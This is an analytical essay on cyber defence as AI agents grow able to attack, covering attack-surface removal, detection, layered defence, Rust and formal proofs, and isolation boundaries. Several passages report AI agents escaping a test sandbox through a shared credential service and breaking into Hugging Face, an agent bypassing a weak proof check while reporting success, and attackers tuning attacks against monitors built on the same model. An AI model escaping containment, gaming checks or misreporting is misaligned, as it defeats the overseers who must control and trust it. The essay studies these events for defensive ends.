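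An AI defender adds to the attack surface, which is a fair point in favour of removal. To limit the danger, the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to give such tools minimal privileges, run them in sandboxes and check their conclusions against the evidence. A sensible arrangement would let the AI read widely but act only by choosing from a short list of responses, which a separate program carries out.

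### Why slow organisations gain last

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, ask which organisations would benefit from AI defence. They contrast companies such as Google with "trailing-edge organisations", which depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches late. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many such organisations have escaped serious attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Murphy and Stone expect that protection to disappear because AI makes each additional attack take little effort.

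Murphy and Stone look at four ways AI helps defenders. It can write fixes faster, but slow installation is usually the bigger problem. It can catch flaws before new code goes into use, though most of the code that companies run is already written. It can keep an accurate list of an organisation's machines and software. And it can recognise intruders on the network, where Murphy and Stone expect defenders "to eventually achieve a decisive advantage". They argue that defenders control every part of the network and can observe all of it if they invest enough, while intruders cannot hide for long if they also have to reach their objective.

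"Eventually" and "if they invest enough" are large qualifications, as Murphy and Stone's example of the credit agency Equifax shows. In March 2017 Equifax began patching a known flaw in its web software but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took eleven weeks to notice. Years earlier, auditors had told the company to automate its patching and keep a proper inventory. Murphy and Stone think an AI-maintained inventory could have found the forgotten application. Either kind of defence, retiring the application or watching its traffic, could then have helped.

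Slow organisations get better code through their suppliers' updates. Detection is harder to pass on because each company has to fit it to its own mix of systems and pay to run it continuously. Specialists who could do this are scarce, and a company that waits for a wave of attacks will be competing with everyone else to hire them. The organisations most exposed to cheap attacks would therefore be the last to get the defence that Murphy and Stone consider most promising.

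Bianco, who has a commercial reason to be optimistic, gives similar estimates. He thinks an attacker can set up AI tools within days for a few hundred dollars at most, while a company needs months to more than a year and at least six figures. He expects defenders to catch up only in the long term. In Expert Insights' *Google Cloud’s Anton Chuvakin*, Chuvakin, whose employer also sells security products, expects the defenders' advantage to come in the long run. Australia similarly advises its agencies to reduce their attack surface and deal with their old systems before adopting AI defence, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

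### Training attackers for the defence

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, want defenders to prepare by building their own AI attackers. Like Murphy and Stone, they think ordinary targets are losing the protection that a shortage of attackers gave them. An attacker can profit from an unreliable agent if it is cheap enough to run. If an attempt costs $1 and a success brings in $10,000, the attacker breaks even by succeeding once in 10,000 attempts.

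AI developers try to prevent such misuse by filtering training data, teaching models to refuse and screening the models' output. Zhuo and colleagues think these safeguards will fail against anyone who retrains an open-weight model. They conclude that attacks by AI agents are inevitable and that defenders need to predict them. A conventional scanner can list a thousand possible flaws, but an agent that tries to exploit them shows which ones it can exploit.

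They make three proposals:

1. Researchers should build tests that cover a whole attack. Existing tests left out important stages, such as chaining several exploits together and controlling compromised machines from outside.
2. Developers should move from agents that follow a workflow written by experts to agents trained by trial and error on simulated networks. The training signal is clear because an exploit either works or fails.
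3. The strongest attacking agents should stay inside isolated, audited ranges. Developers would use the records of their attacks to train separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair, and would release those.

Zhuo and colleagues answer the objections that criminals may be slow to adopt AI agents and that AI progress may stall. Events in 2026 have largely proved them right on both. A more serious weakness is that their plan depends on isolation. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate reported that OpenAI models had escaped from a cyber evaluation, partly through a zero-day in third-party software, and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion. The evaluation was testing the same skills that Zhuo and colleagues want to train.

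It is also unclear how far the defence-only agents would stay defensive, because an agent that can explain the root cause of a flaw can also show its user where to attack. Much of what the proposal would produce, such as patches and tests that stop old flaws returning, is for repairing software before an attack rather than detecting one. The proposal would help detection mainly by giving defenders realistic examples of how AI intruders behave.

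### Living with a race

Critics object that answering AI with AI commits defenders to an endless race. For finding flaws, there is an argument that the race could end. Murphy and Stone describe a 2019 model by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who reason that a fixed system has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough could find them all. In a simple version, a system has N flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability x, independently. The number that the attacker finds and the defender misses is then, on average,

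N × x × (1 − x)

With 100 flaws, this gives 9 when x is 10%, 25 when it is 50%, and about 1 when it is 99%. Equal progress on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. But one flaw may be enough to get in, and every update to a real system can add new ones.

Li and Zhu expect any defence that learns from examples to be in a permanent race with attackers. For example, when software is trained to recognise malicious programs, attackers alter their programs until it misses them, defenders retrain it, and the attackers alter their programs again. Li and Zhu also think attackers will keep an advantage, because defenders must also avoid false alarms and keep services running.

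Li and Zhu redefine a defender's success as limiting the damage, keeping essential services running and recovering quickly, which they call resilience. Before an attack, the organisation keeps spare systems and varies its software so that one flaw cannot disable everything. During the attack, AI agents isolate the affected parts and move work elsewhere. Afterwards, they reconstruct what the intruder did and fix the weaknesses that allowed it. Because the framework is theoretical, Li and Zhu make a better case for the goal than for AI agents' ability to achieve it.

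Resilience suits some attacks much better than others. A hospital can restore encrypted files from a backup, and the faster it recovers, the less harm the attack does. But recovery could not restore the privacy of the 148 million people whose data was stolen from Equifax. To defend against theft, a company has to stop the intruder before the data leaves, or limit how much of it one intruder can reach. Bianco advises companies to limit intruders' reach by dividing their networks and restricting accounts, on the assumption that detection and response "won't always be fast enough".

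## The case for combining both, and where the views really differ

Almost nobody in this dispute wants only one kind of defence. Bianco would also divide networks, and Hutchins would also automate some responses. The view that organisations need both is called defence in depth. Any single defence will sometimes fail, so there should be another to back it up.

OpenAI made a detailed case for this view after July 2026, when AI agents it was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. It says each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls, some to prevent an attack, some to detect it and some to limit the damage. OpenAI expects agents to attack the controls too, so it says those also need protection.

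Closed attack paths can reopen, sometimes through several unrelated changes over a few weeks. OpenAI therefore also wants organisations to have their own AI agents constantly try to break the most important guarantees, such as that no test machine can reach the internet.

The two kinds of defence can also strengthen each other. A barrier that delays an intruder gives defenders more time to react, and it can produce unusually clear alerts. If a firewall blocks connections between laptops that have no legitimate need to connect, a single blocked attempt is a strong sign of an intruder. Detection can help defenders notice when somebody has accidentally reopened a closed path.

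### What another layer is worth

Three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time, as in the earlier example, all fail together only 0.1% of the time. Now add a 5% chance of a single event that defeats all three at once, such as the theft of an administrator's password that every layer accepts. Writing c for the chance of that shared cause and b for each layer's own failure rate:

P(all three fail) = c + (1 − c) × b³ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%

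The shared cause makes a breach about 51 times as likely. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the chance of a breach to 5.01%, while halving the chance of the shared cause would lower it to 2.6%. A company in this position should deal with the password instead of buying more layers.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to methods for making AI systems safe. Ten methods that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method if it fails in different circumstances from the others.

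Real layers can be far from independent. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on the actions of AI agents, using 1,119 sample actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but both did so 5.2% of the time. The fixed rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges both missed only 1.3%, about what we would expect if their errors were independent.

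By the formula above, the two judges performed as if 4.8% of the dangerous actions defeated both at once. Yang could not tell whether the models share a weakness or some actions are hard for any model to recognise. Pairing judges from different companies helped little.

This is good evidence for mixing different mechanisms, but nobody in the test was trying to beat the checks, and an attacker who knows the rules can write a command that none of them matches. Even without such an attacker, the rules missed 53% of one set of cases, mostly about cloud systems. Fixed rules are also a form of detection, so the result supports combining detection with reducing attack surface only by analogy.

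### How layers come to fail together

Shared credentials are the most familiar cause. At OpenAI, many of the isolated research workloads used one login for an internal service that supplied software packages. The service could reach the internet, and the agents used it to escape their isolation. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) traced the whole escalation to this one shared service, which had broader access than it needed.

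Running a sandbox, its firewall and its monitoring software on one machine has a similar effect, because an intruder who takes over that machine's operating system may be able to switch off all three. Since the incident, OpenAI has been enforcing network limits separately at the sandbox and in the wider cluster of machines, and preventing workloads from changing their own limits.

The newest shared cause is the AI model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers a company that uses related models to write, defend and test its software. A kind of flaw that these models tend to overlook can pass every stage. In one experiment the paper cites, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running 23 different models, write 48 versions of the same program, and many failed in the same way. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, and that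 a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. If so, a monitor may be too lenient towards an attacker built on the same model. An attacker with access to that model can also test attacks on a private copy until one gets through.

Relying on one AI supplier is risky because a commercial model's safeguards may block defenders' requests during an attack. Hugging Face had to switch to an open-weight model in the middle of the breach, and the Cloud Security Alliance recommends vetting such a model in advance.

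Layered defence has long been used to prevent accidents. It is usually pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends this approach for general-purpose AI, but warns that it is unlikely to be enough on its own, because it focuses on accidents and malfunctions. An attacker deliberately looks for a place where the holes already line up, rather than hitting one by chance as an accident does.

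The FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic described was in such a place. The compiler's protection had a gap there, and FreeBSD does not randomise its kernel's location in memory. An attacker still needed a code that depended on the server's identity and start time, but a related service on the same machine would give anyone enough information to work out both. Mythos Preview found this combination after scanning hundreds of files for several hours.

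If the 5% in the example is the chance that any one attempt succeeds, 20 independent attempts give the attacker a 64% chance of getting in. If it instead means that one company in 20 has a fatal shared weakness, repeated attempts do not help against the other 19, but an attacker with cheap AI agents can check all 20 companies and break into the weak one.

Removing shared causes is still not enough if every layer only slows the attacker down. In another case, Anthropic's researchers and Mythos Preview defeated each layer separately, chaining a browser flaw with an escape from the browser's sandbox and a flaw in the operating system. Opening their webpage would have let an attacker write to the operating system's kernel.

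### Where the next dollar should go

"Use both" is sound advice, but it does not help a hospital choose between replacing an old server and paying for monitoring when it can afford only one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

A better question is which defence would reduce expected loss more per dollar, on this system, given what is already in place. Expected loss is the chance of a breach multiplied by the damage it would do:

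saving per dollar = (yearly chance of a breach × loss × fraction prevented) ÷ yearly cost

*Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) has figures that fit this formula. For information companies it uses a 1.5% chance of a data breach and a median loss of $170,000, which gives an expected loss of $2,550. A firewall costs $2,960 and prevents 80% of losses, so it saves $2,040, less than it costs. For a company that stood to lose $17 million, the same firewall would save $204,000. (The median probably understates the case for the firewall, because a few very large breaches pull the average up.)

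This example uses invented numbers to compare the two defences. A company's research archive has a 5% chance each year of a $10 million breach, and its online shop has a 20% chance of a $2 million breach. The expected loss is $500,000 a year for the archive and $400,000 for the shop.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Loss prevented | Saved per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the archive | $100,000 | 90%, or $450,000 | $4.50 |
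| Monitor the archive | $100,000 | 50%, or $250,000 | $2.50 |
| Monitor the shop | $100,000 | 50%, or $200,000 | $2.00 |
| Rewrite the shop's software | $400,000 | 40%, or $160,000 | $0.40 |

The company should disconnect the archive first. Little risk would remain there afterward, so monitoring the archive would save only 25 cents per dollar spent. The next purchase should therefore be monitoring for the shop. Neither "removal first" nor "detection first" is the right rule for both systems. The ranking can also change with the attackers. If AI tripled the shop's chance of a breach, the rewrite would save $1.20 per dollar spent, enough to pay for itself.

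How well a defence works alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to other defences. Yang added a set of cloud rules that cut the fixed rules' misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three AI judges had missed.

Real companies seldom have such clear numbers. According to the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs*, measurement in cybersecurity is too poor for governments to rank practices by how well they work. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024), which reviewed 18 studies of real organisations, is probably the best attempt at a ranking. Managing the attack surface came first and fast patching second, with monitoring useful but behind both. In data from the insurance broker Marsh, companies that hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim, and those that monitored individual machines were 2.23 times less likely.

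This favours structural reduction, though less strongly than it appears from the numbers. Companies that harden their systems well probably do other things well too, and few of the studies could separate cause from correlation. Outsiders can scan for open ports but not for good monitoring, so the evidence on monitoring comes from questionnaires. The term "attack surface management" covers both closing ports, which removes a path, and general hardening, which the Astra models overcame on AISI's range. All the data predate AI agents that could take over a network.

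### Six questions about the facts

People who accept the marginal question can still disagree about what to buy, because they estimate its inputs differently. Most of the dispute is about six questions that evidence can help answer.

1. **How much does removing a class of flaw remove?** A memory-safe rewrite is worth a great deal if memory errors are behind most serious break-ins. It is worth less if attackers can easily switch to stolen passwords or errors in a program's logic.
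2. **Do isolation boundaries hold?** The case for confinement depends on how often attackers get through sandboxes, virtual machines and air gaps, and how much effort it takes them.
3. **Can detection keep pace?** Murphy and Stone expect defenders to win this contest eventually. Dave Chismon of the NCSC is more pessimistic about the near term. As Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September, Chismon thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that automated defences will struggle to keep up. Tests that put AI attackers against an active defence would help to settle this.
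4. **Can anyone change old systems in time?** A rewrite that takes five years does nothing about next year's attackers. In one insurer's data, cited by Woods and Seymour, companies running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.
5. **What can defenders do about access that has to stay open?** Some exposure comes with doing business. In one study of web-hosting companies, also in the review, size explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding dozens of security measurements explained only another 3%. Stolen logins are a particular problem, because a company cannot abolish logins and an intruder using one can look like an employee. Over the summer of 2026, models from four leading developers reached real systems during security tests, and according to Martin most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.
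6. **Does the answer change when the attacker is an AI agent inside the developer's own systems?** Such an agent starts behind the outer defences, with access it needs for its work. But the developer controls its whole environment, can record everything it does and can shut it down.

How much a company needs from either removal or detection depends on what the other can do. A company that cannot replace its old systems for five years needs detection to work in the meantime. If detection cannot keep pace with attackers, the company may have to disconnect those systems and do without whatever they did online.

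## How much safer languages and proofs remove

Defenders know how to remove memory errors better than any other class of flaw. Safer programming languages prevent nearly all of them, and Google has published several years of Android figures that indicate how much difference this makes. Mathematical proof can also rule out other kinds of flaw, but only those that somebody has described precisely.

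### Two memory errors and how Rust stops them

A program keeps its data in blocks of memory. C and C++, the languages in which most operating systems and browsers are written, do not check that a program reads and writes only within the intended block.

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a bug that leaks memory. A function reads from a 64-byte block and keeps track of its position. It should limit each request to the number of bytes left, but by mistake it limits each request to the size of the whole block. A first request for 40 bytes works. A second request for 40 passes the check because 40 is less than 64, but only 24 bytes are left. The caller also receives 16 bytes past the end of the block that belong to something else, perhaps a password.

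A buffer overflow is the same mistake made while writing to memory, and it is usually worse. According to Anthropic, in the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview exploited, the server copied up to 400 bytes from a network packet into a space with room for 96. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory, including the record of where the processor should go next, so whoever wrote the packet could control what the server did.

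A use-after-free bug occurs when a program uses memory it has already released. Suppose a program stores a user's details in a block of memory, including whether they are an administrator. When the user logs out, the program releases the block, but another part of the program still holds its address. An attacker then sends a message, which the program happens to store in the same block. When the program next uses the old address to check for administrator rights, it reads bytes that the attacker chose.

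Rust stops the first two errors with bounds checks, which compare each position with the block's length before the program uses it. In the example, the second request would be for bytes 40 to 80 of a 64-byte block, so Rust would halt the program. The bug is still there, and an attacker might use it to crash the program repeatedly, but they get no data.

Rust prevents use-after-free with a rule called ownership, which the compiler enforces before the program ever runs. Each piece of data has one owner, and its memory is released when the owner is finished with it. Other parts of the program can only borrow the data, and no borrow may outlast the owner. The compiler rejects this program:

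```rust
let user = String::from("alice");
let name = &user;      // borrow the data
drop(user);            // release its memory
println!("{name}");    // use the borrowed data
```

The third line would release memory that the fourth line still needs.

The exception is code that handles raw memory, for example to control hardware or call a C library, because the compiler cannot tell whether an address is valid. Programmers put such code in blocks marked `unsafe` and are responsible for its correctness. Most of Rust's other checks still apply inside these blocks.

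### What Android's figures show

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported in November 2025 that memory errors had fallen below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. The usual industry figure is about 70%. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall simply because other flaws became more common. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in Rust, and a lot of the old C and C++ is still in use.

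Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical rate for C and C++ was about 1,000 per million.

The estimate is based on a single flaw, but that is not its main problem. If flaws turn up at random, finding one is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an expected number as high as 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines. That would still be about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

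A bigger worry is that this was not a controlled trial, since Google did not choose at random which parts of Android to write in Rust. The C and C++ rate is also historical. People have had much longer to find flaws in that code, and the newer Rust code may contain many that nobody has found yet. But these biases would have to be enormous to close the gap. To match the C and C++ rate, Android's Rust code would need to contain about 5,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities, and Google had found one.

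About 4% of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is inside `unsafe` blocks. If those lines were as dangerous as C, they should contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep concludes that even unsafe Rust is much safer than C, and suggests this is partly because programmers keep it in small, separate pieces and reviewers check it more carefully.

The figures also suggest that safer code is not slower to produce. Google's engineers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Google compared only changes that its own engineers made to Android, and matched them by size. Many of the engineers worked in both languages, which makes it less likely that Rust attracted better programmers, though Rust may still have been used for easier tasks. The figures don't cover the cost of rewriting old code.

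The one flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library, and Google fixed it before any public release. It would have been hard to exploit anyway, because Scudo, the Android component that allocates memory, surrounds large blocks with guard pages, which no program may touch. This overflow wrote one byte after another, so it was bound to hit a guard page and crash the program before it reached anything useful. However, not all phone makers use Scudo. Google's crash reports also did not clearly show that an overflow had caused the crash, which slowed the investigation. Google has since fixed the reports.

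### The code outside the guarantee

The average number of vulnerabilities per million lines is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can choose which lines to study. Unsafe code tends to be where a program interacts with hardware or other programs, and in some software that is the boundary an attacker wants to cross.

Mythos Preview, for example, found a flaw in a memory-safe virtual machine monitor, the kind of program that keeps cloud customers apart. According to Carlini and colleagues, the error was in an unsafe operation and let a malicious customer's virtual machine write into the monitor's memory. An attacker could easily have used it to crash the host machine, and possibly as one step in a takeover.

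Carlini and colleagues did not name the program. On the same day, 7 April 2026, AWS announced an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, an open-source monitor written in Rust, and thanked Anthropic for reporting it (*CVE-2026-5747*, 2026). This is probably the same flaw, though neither company has said so. An attacker with full control of a virtual machine could trigger the error by changing a virtual device's settings after the device had started. To run code on the host, they would need something more, such as a custom operating system kernel in the virtual machine. The vulnerable feature was off by default, and AWS said none of its own services were affected.

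So Rust had confined the danger to a small part of the program, but that part enforced the boundary between customers. Reviewers, or AI agents, can still find the remaining work more easily by concentrating on the unsafe blocks, and some are trying to prove them correct. According to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*, volunteers writing safety conditions by hand had covered only a small fraction of Rust's standard library when progress levelled off in October 2025. A tool called Autoharness now generates the checks for each eligible function automatically.

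Safe languages also depend on software written in unsafe ones. Python programmers cannot normally cause a memory error, but CPython, the program that runs nearly all Python code, is largely written in C. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, then test the copies and prove properties of them. With 16% of CPython done, they had 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs could let ordinary Python code crash CPython or corrupt its memory. Such bugs matter most to a service that runs strangers' Python programs and relies on the language to contain them.

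### What the seL4 proof covers

Formal verification can rule out any class of flaw that people can define exactly, not just the one that memory safety rules out. Its best-known success is seL4, a microkernel (the minimal core of an operating system) that controls which programs may use which memory and which may communicate.

The developers first wrote a specification, a mathematical description of what each kernel operation should do. They then proved that the C code does exactly this in every possible state, "and nothing more". For some processors, they also proved that the machine code matches the C, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Further proofs show that the specification enforces security, for example by preventing one program from changing another's data without permission. Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program, verifies most of this chain of proofs.

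The specification never allows the kernel to write past the end of a block, so code that matches the specification has no buffer overflows. For the same reason, such code is free of many other common errors.

seL4 reports no functional defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the first proof was finished in 2009. The project has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is also open about defects elsewhere in the kernel. Over the same period its developers found some in the multicore version, the start-up code and other parts that the proofs do not cover. This is a more informative comparison than Android's, because much the same people wrote both kinds of code for the same kernel.

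A proof holds against any attacker, however capable, provided that its assumptions are true. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, and each one is a place where an attacker could still look:

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | A flaw there could give an attacker control of the kernel |
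| The processor behaves as the mathematical model describes | A program might reach memory that the kernel had denied it |
| No device writes to memory on its own, or its driver is verified | A network card could overwrite the kernel |
| Secrets leak only through channels in the model | A program could infer a secret by timing another program |

The last assumption is known to be false. The confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing, as the seL4 project acknowledges. A later test of isolation boundaries covers hardware, but these rows already show why readers should ask what exactly was proved when a system is described as "mathematically proven".

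### A helicopter that hackers could not take over

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested these methods against professional hackers in a programme called HACMS. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report that the hackers first attacked a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. The quadcopter was trivial to compromise, and the helicopter took less than an hour.

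Engineers then rewrote critical parts of the software in a memory-safe language, made the aircraft reject commands that were malformed or came from an unauthorised sender, and put seL4 on the computer that communicated with the ground. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that this computer had two partitions, one for the security-critical code and one for the camera software, which ran on ordinary Linux. The engineers could therefore leave the old camera software mostly as it was.

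According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the hackers spent six weeks attacking the rebuilt helicopter and failed, although they had the source code and design documents and attended design meetings. DARPA then let them run any code they liked inside the camera partition, with full administrator rights. They could not break out of the partition, even when the team repeated the test in flight with two pilots on board.

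This is unusually good evidence for structural reduction. The same hackers attacked the same aircraft before and after the changes, they knew everything about it, and the test included the situation that matters most for confinement, in which an attacker already controls part of the system. But the engineers also changed the language, layout and authentication, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The flight-control computer kept an unverified commercial operating system, which the team accepted because outsiders could reach it only through the protected computer. The hackers were also human and had only weeks, so they may have tested the assumptions less thoroughly than today's AI agents could.

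Some attacks can succeed even when the software works exactly as proved. Cofer and colleagues say their design cannot stop an attacker from jamming the radio, or stop one who has stolen an authorised operator's identity from giving the aircraft any order, including an order to crash. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds that HACMS did not consider commands that look harmless but make the aircraft fail.

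### When AI writes the proofs

Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years, so hardly anyone else did anything similar. AI is rapidly reducing the labour. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* presented a theorem from seL4 that existing language models still failed to prove, even after several rounds of correcting their errors. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in work with the company Theorem.

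Anthropic and Theorem avoided the slow task of writing specifications by reusing tests. Many open-source projects have a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds random data to a library to see whether it crashes. The researchers automatically turned each harness into a theorem stating that the program finishes without a memory error or other crash for every input smaller than 64 MB. Claude then wrote a proof, and a separate program, Rocq, checked it.

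A typical proof was about 600,000 lines long, but nobody has to read it if the checker and the theorem are sound. When Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library and proved the new version. It found hundreds of bugs this way, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

In April, Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on about a thousand projects from the same public collection, and it took full control of ten fully patched targets. The 123 libraries would make up perhaps an eighth of a set that size.

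Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness is a poor specification. In their example, the harness opens the 64-byte block, reads once and stops. Claude's method could correctly prove that this never crashes, yet any program that reads twice would still trigger the over-read. They propose harnesses that try every permitted sequence of calls, and have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges because the proofs are much harder. The objection is sound, although proving one use of a library safe is still worth more than testing that use randomly. People may see the word "verified" and assume that it covers the whole library.

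A specification can also be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved together. One encoder passed although it worked for only one of its intended settings, and a function that derived encryption keys passed with parts in the wrong order. In another case, an agent bypassed a weak check and reported success.

One precaution is to let only people decide what to prove. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), researchers set fixed requirements for the public functions of two cryptographic libraries already in use. Their system, CryptoProver, wrote the internal specifications and proofs without changing the code that runs. The system also checked for edits to protected files and for proofs that the agent had copied from the project's history.

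### Attacking verified software with AI

The most direct test so far of verified software against an AI attacker is a small one from April 2026, described in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The target was lean-zip, a file compression and decompression program that ten AI agents had written and verified. A researcher removed the proofs and documentation so that they would not discourage the attacker, then gave the code to a Claude agent. The agent ran 16 automated testers for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs.

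It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere in the program. One was in the unverified code that opens ZIP archives, which trusted the file size written in an archive, so a 156-byte file that claimed to contain exabytes of data could crash the program.

The second bug was in Lean's own runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24, but a 64-bit computer counts only up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then starts again at zero. If an attacker asked for the maximum, the sum became

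(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23 → 23

and the program would copy a potentially huge amount of data into a 23-byte block. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct.

This is the same pattern as in seL4 and HACMS, this time with an AI attacker, though one agent working for a weekend is a modest attack by the standards of December 2026. It suggests that attackers will target the trusted computing base and that defenders should make it as small as they can.

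The proof checker is also part of that base. seL4's developers advise people to worry about the assumptions rather than the checker. That was sensible when experts wrote proofs in good faith, but AI systems now produce millions of lines of proof, and training that rewards accepted proofs can also reward tricking the checker. Lean's checker had several exploitable flaws in 2026. Lean repaired one on 22 July that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026), and another six days later (Lean, 2026). Either flaw could make the checker accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. The second came to light through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, as skybrian recounts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

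Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a related weakness. Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different results for one text operation, and that contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean listed the compiler among the proof's assumptions, so a careful reader could have noticed that the proof depended on it.

Lean's developers fixed these problems quickly, and proofs that did not exploit them remain valid. A second, independently written checker would catch many false proofs, but not all. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the flaw that Lean fixed on 28 July, showed that one proof could exploit both that flaw and a separate bug in another checker.

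### Where attackers go instead

Suppose a defender removes memory errors completely. Some attackers who would have used one will get in another way, so the share of break-ins prevented is

s × (1 − r)

where s is the share of break-ins that depend on a memory error, and r is the fraction of those attackers who find a substitute.

For makers of phones and browsers, s is probably high. Android's *Memory safety* notes that memory errors make up the vast majority of the zero-days Google's Project Zero team has recorded in real attacks. But that record covers only zero-days, so it excludes attacks that used guessed passwords or old flaws the victim had not patched.

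Ordinary companies seem to face mostly such intruders. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses exploited in the autumn's AI-driven attacks was new, and most of the AI models that reached real systems during security tests last summer used basic means such as exposed credentials. These few reports and cases suggest that s is low, but they do not give a reliable value because they are not a count of breaches.

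AI is likely to raise r. Mythos Preview also found many logic errors, where a program does what its code says but not what its owner wanted. Some let strangers log in without a password or two-factor code, and others let them make themselves administrators. A faithful rewrite in Rust would have kept these errors. Logic errors used to be hard to find automatically because the program does nothing obviously forbidden, such as crashing, but Mythos Preview can infer what a login page is for and detect when it fails.

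Memory errors still suit AI attackers particularly well because standard tools can confirm them with near certainty. When Anthropic sent the makers of Firefox 112 memory bugs that an earlier Claude model had found, all 112 were real. Removing memory errors therefore denies attackers the flaws that give AI the clearest feedback during a search. The difference is smaller when compared with login errors, because an attacker can check a suspected login error by trying to log in.

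Proofs can prevent some of these substitutes. The HACMS team proved that the aircraft would reject unauthenticated commands, which is a property of the software's logic, and seL4 has a verified tool that sets up access rights exactly as a developer describes them. Someone still has to describe the right access, and proofs about the software don't help distinguish a thief with a valid password from the employee it belongs to.

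In an invented example, a phone maker with an s of 80% and an r of 25% would prevent 60% of break-ins by removing memory errors, while an accounting firm with an s of 5% and an r of 80% would prevent 1%. The firm benefits from safer phones and browsers whenever it updates them, but it would waste money by rewriting its own software in Rust before dealing with its passwords.

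## Whether isolation boundaries hold

Even with safer code and proofs, intruders can exploit the remaining flaws or log in with stolen passwords, so defenders also need isolation boundaries. No boundary separates two systems completely, so defenders have to trust whatever the systems still share.

| Boundary | What the two sides still share | What defenders have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | People, removable drives, suppliers and physical surroundings | Checks on everything that people carry across |
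| One-way link (data diode) | A link that carries data in one direction | The link's hardware and the checks on what it carries |
| Separate machines on a network | Network services and accounts | Every service that accepts connections from the other side |
| Virtual machines | One physical computer | The processor and the program that divides it up |
| Containers | One computer and one operating system kernel | The whole kernel |

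### Air gaps and the drives that cross them

An air-gapped network still needs updates and new data, and people often carry these in on USB drives. Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in 2010, travelled the same way. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) describes how it used zero-days and infected drives to reach isolated industrial control systems, particularly in nuclear facilities. Its best-known target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it damaged centrifuges. The worm carried its instructions with it, so it could do this without contacting its makers.

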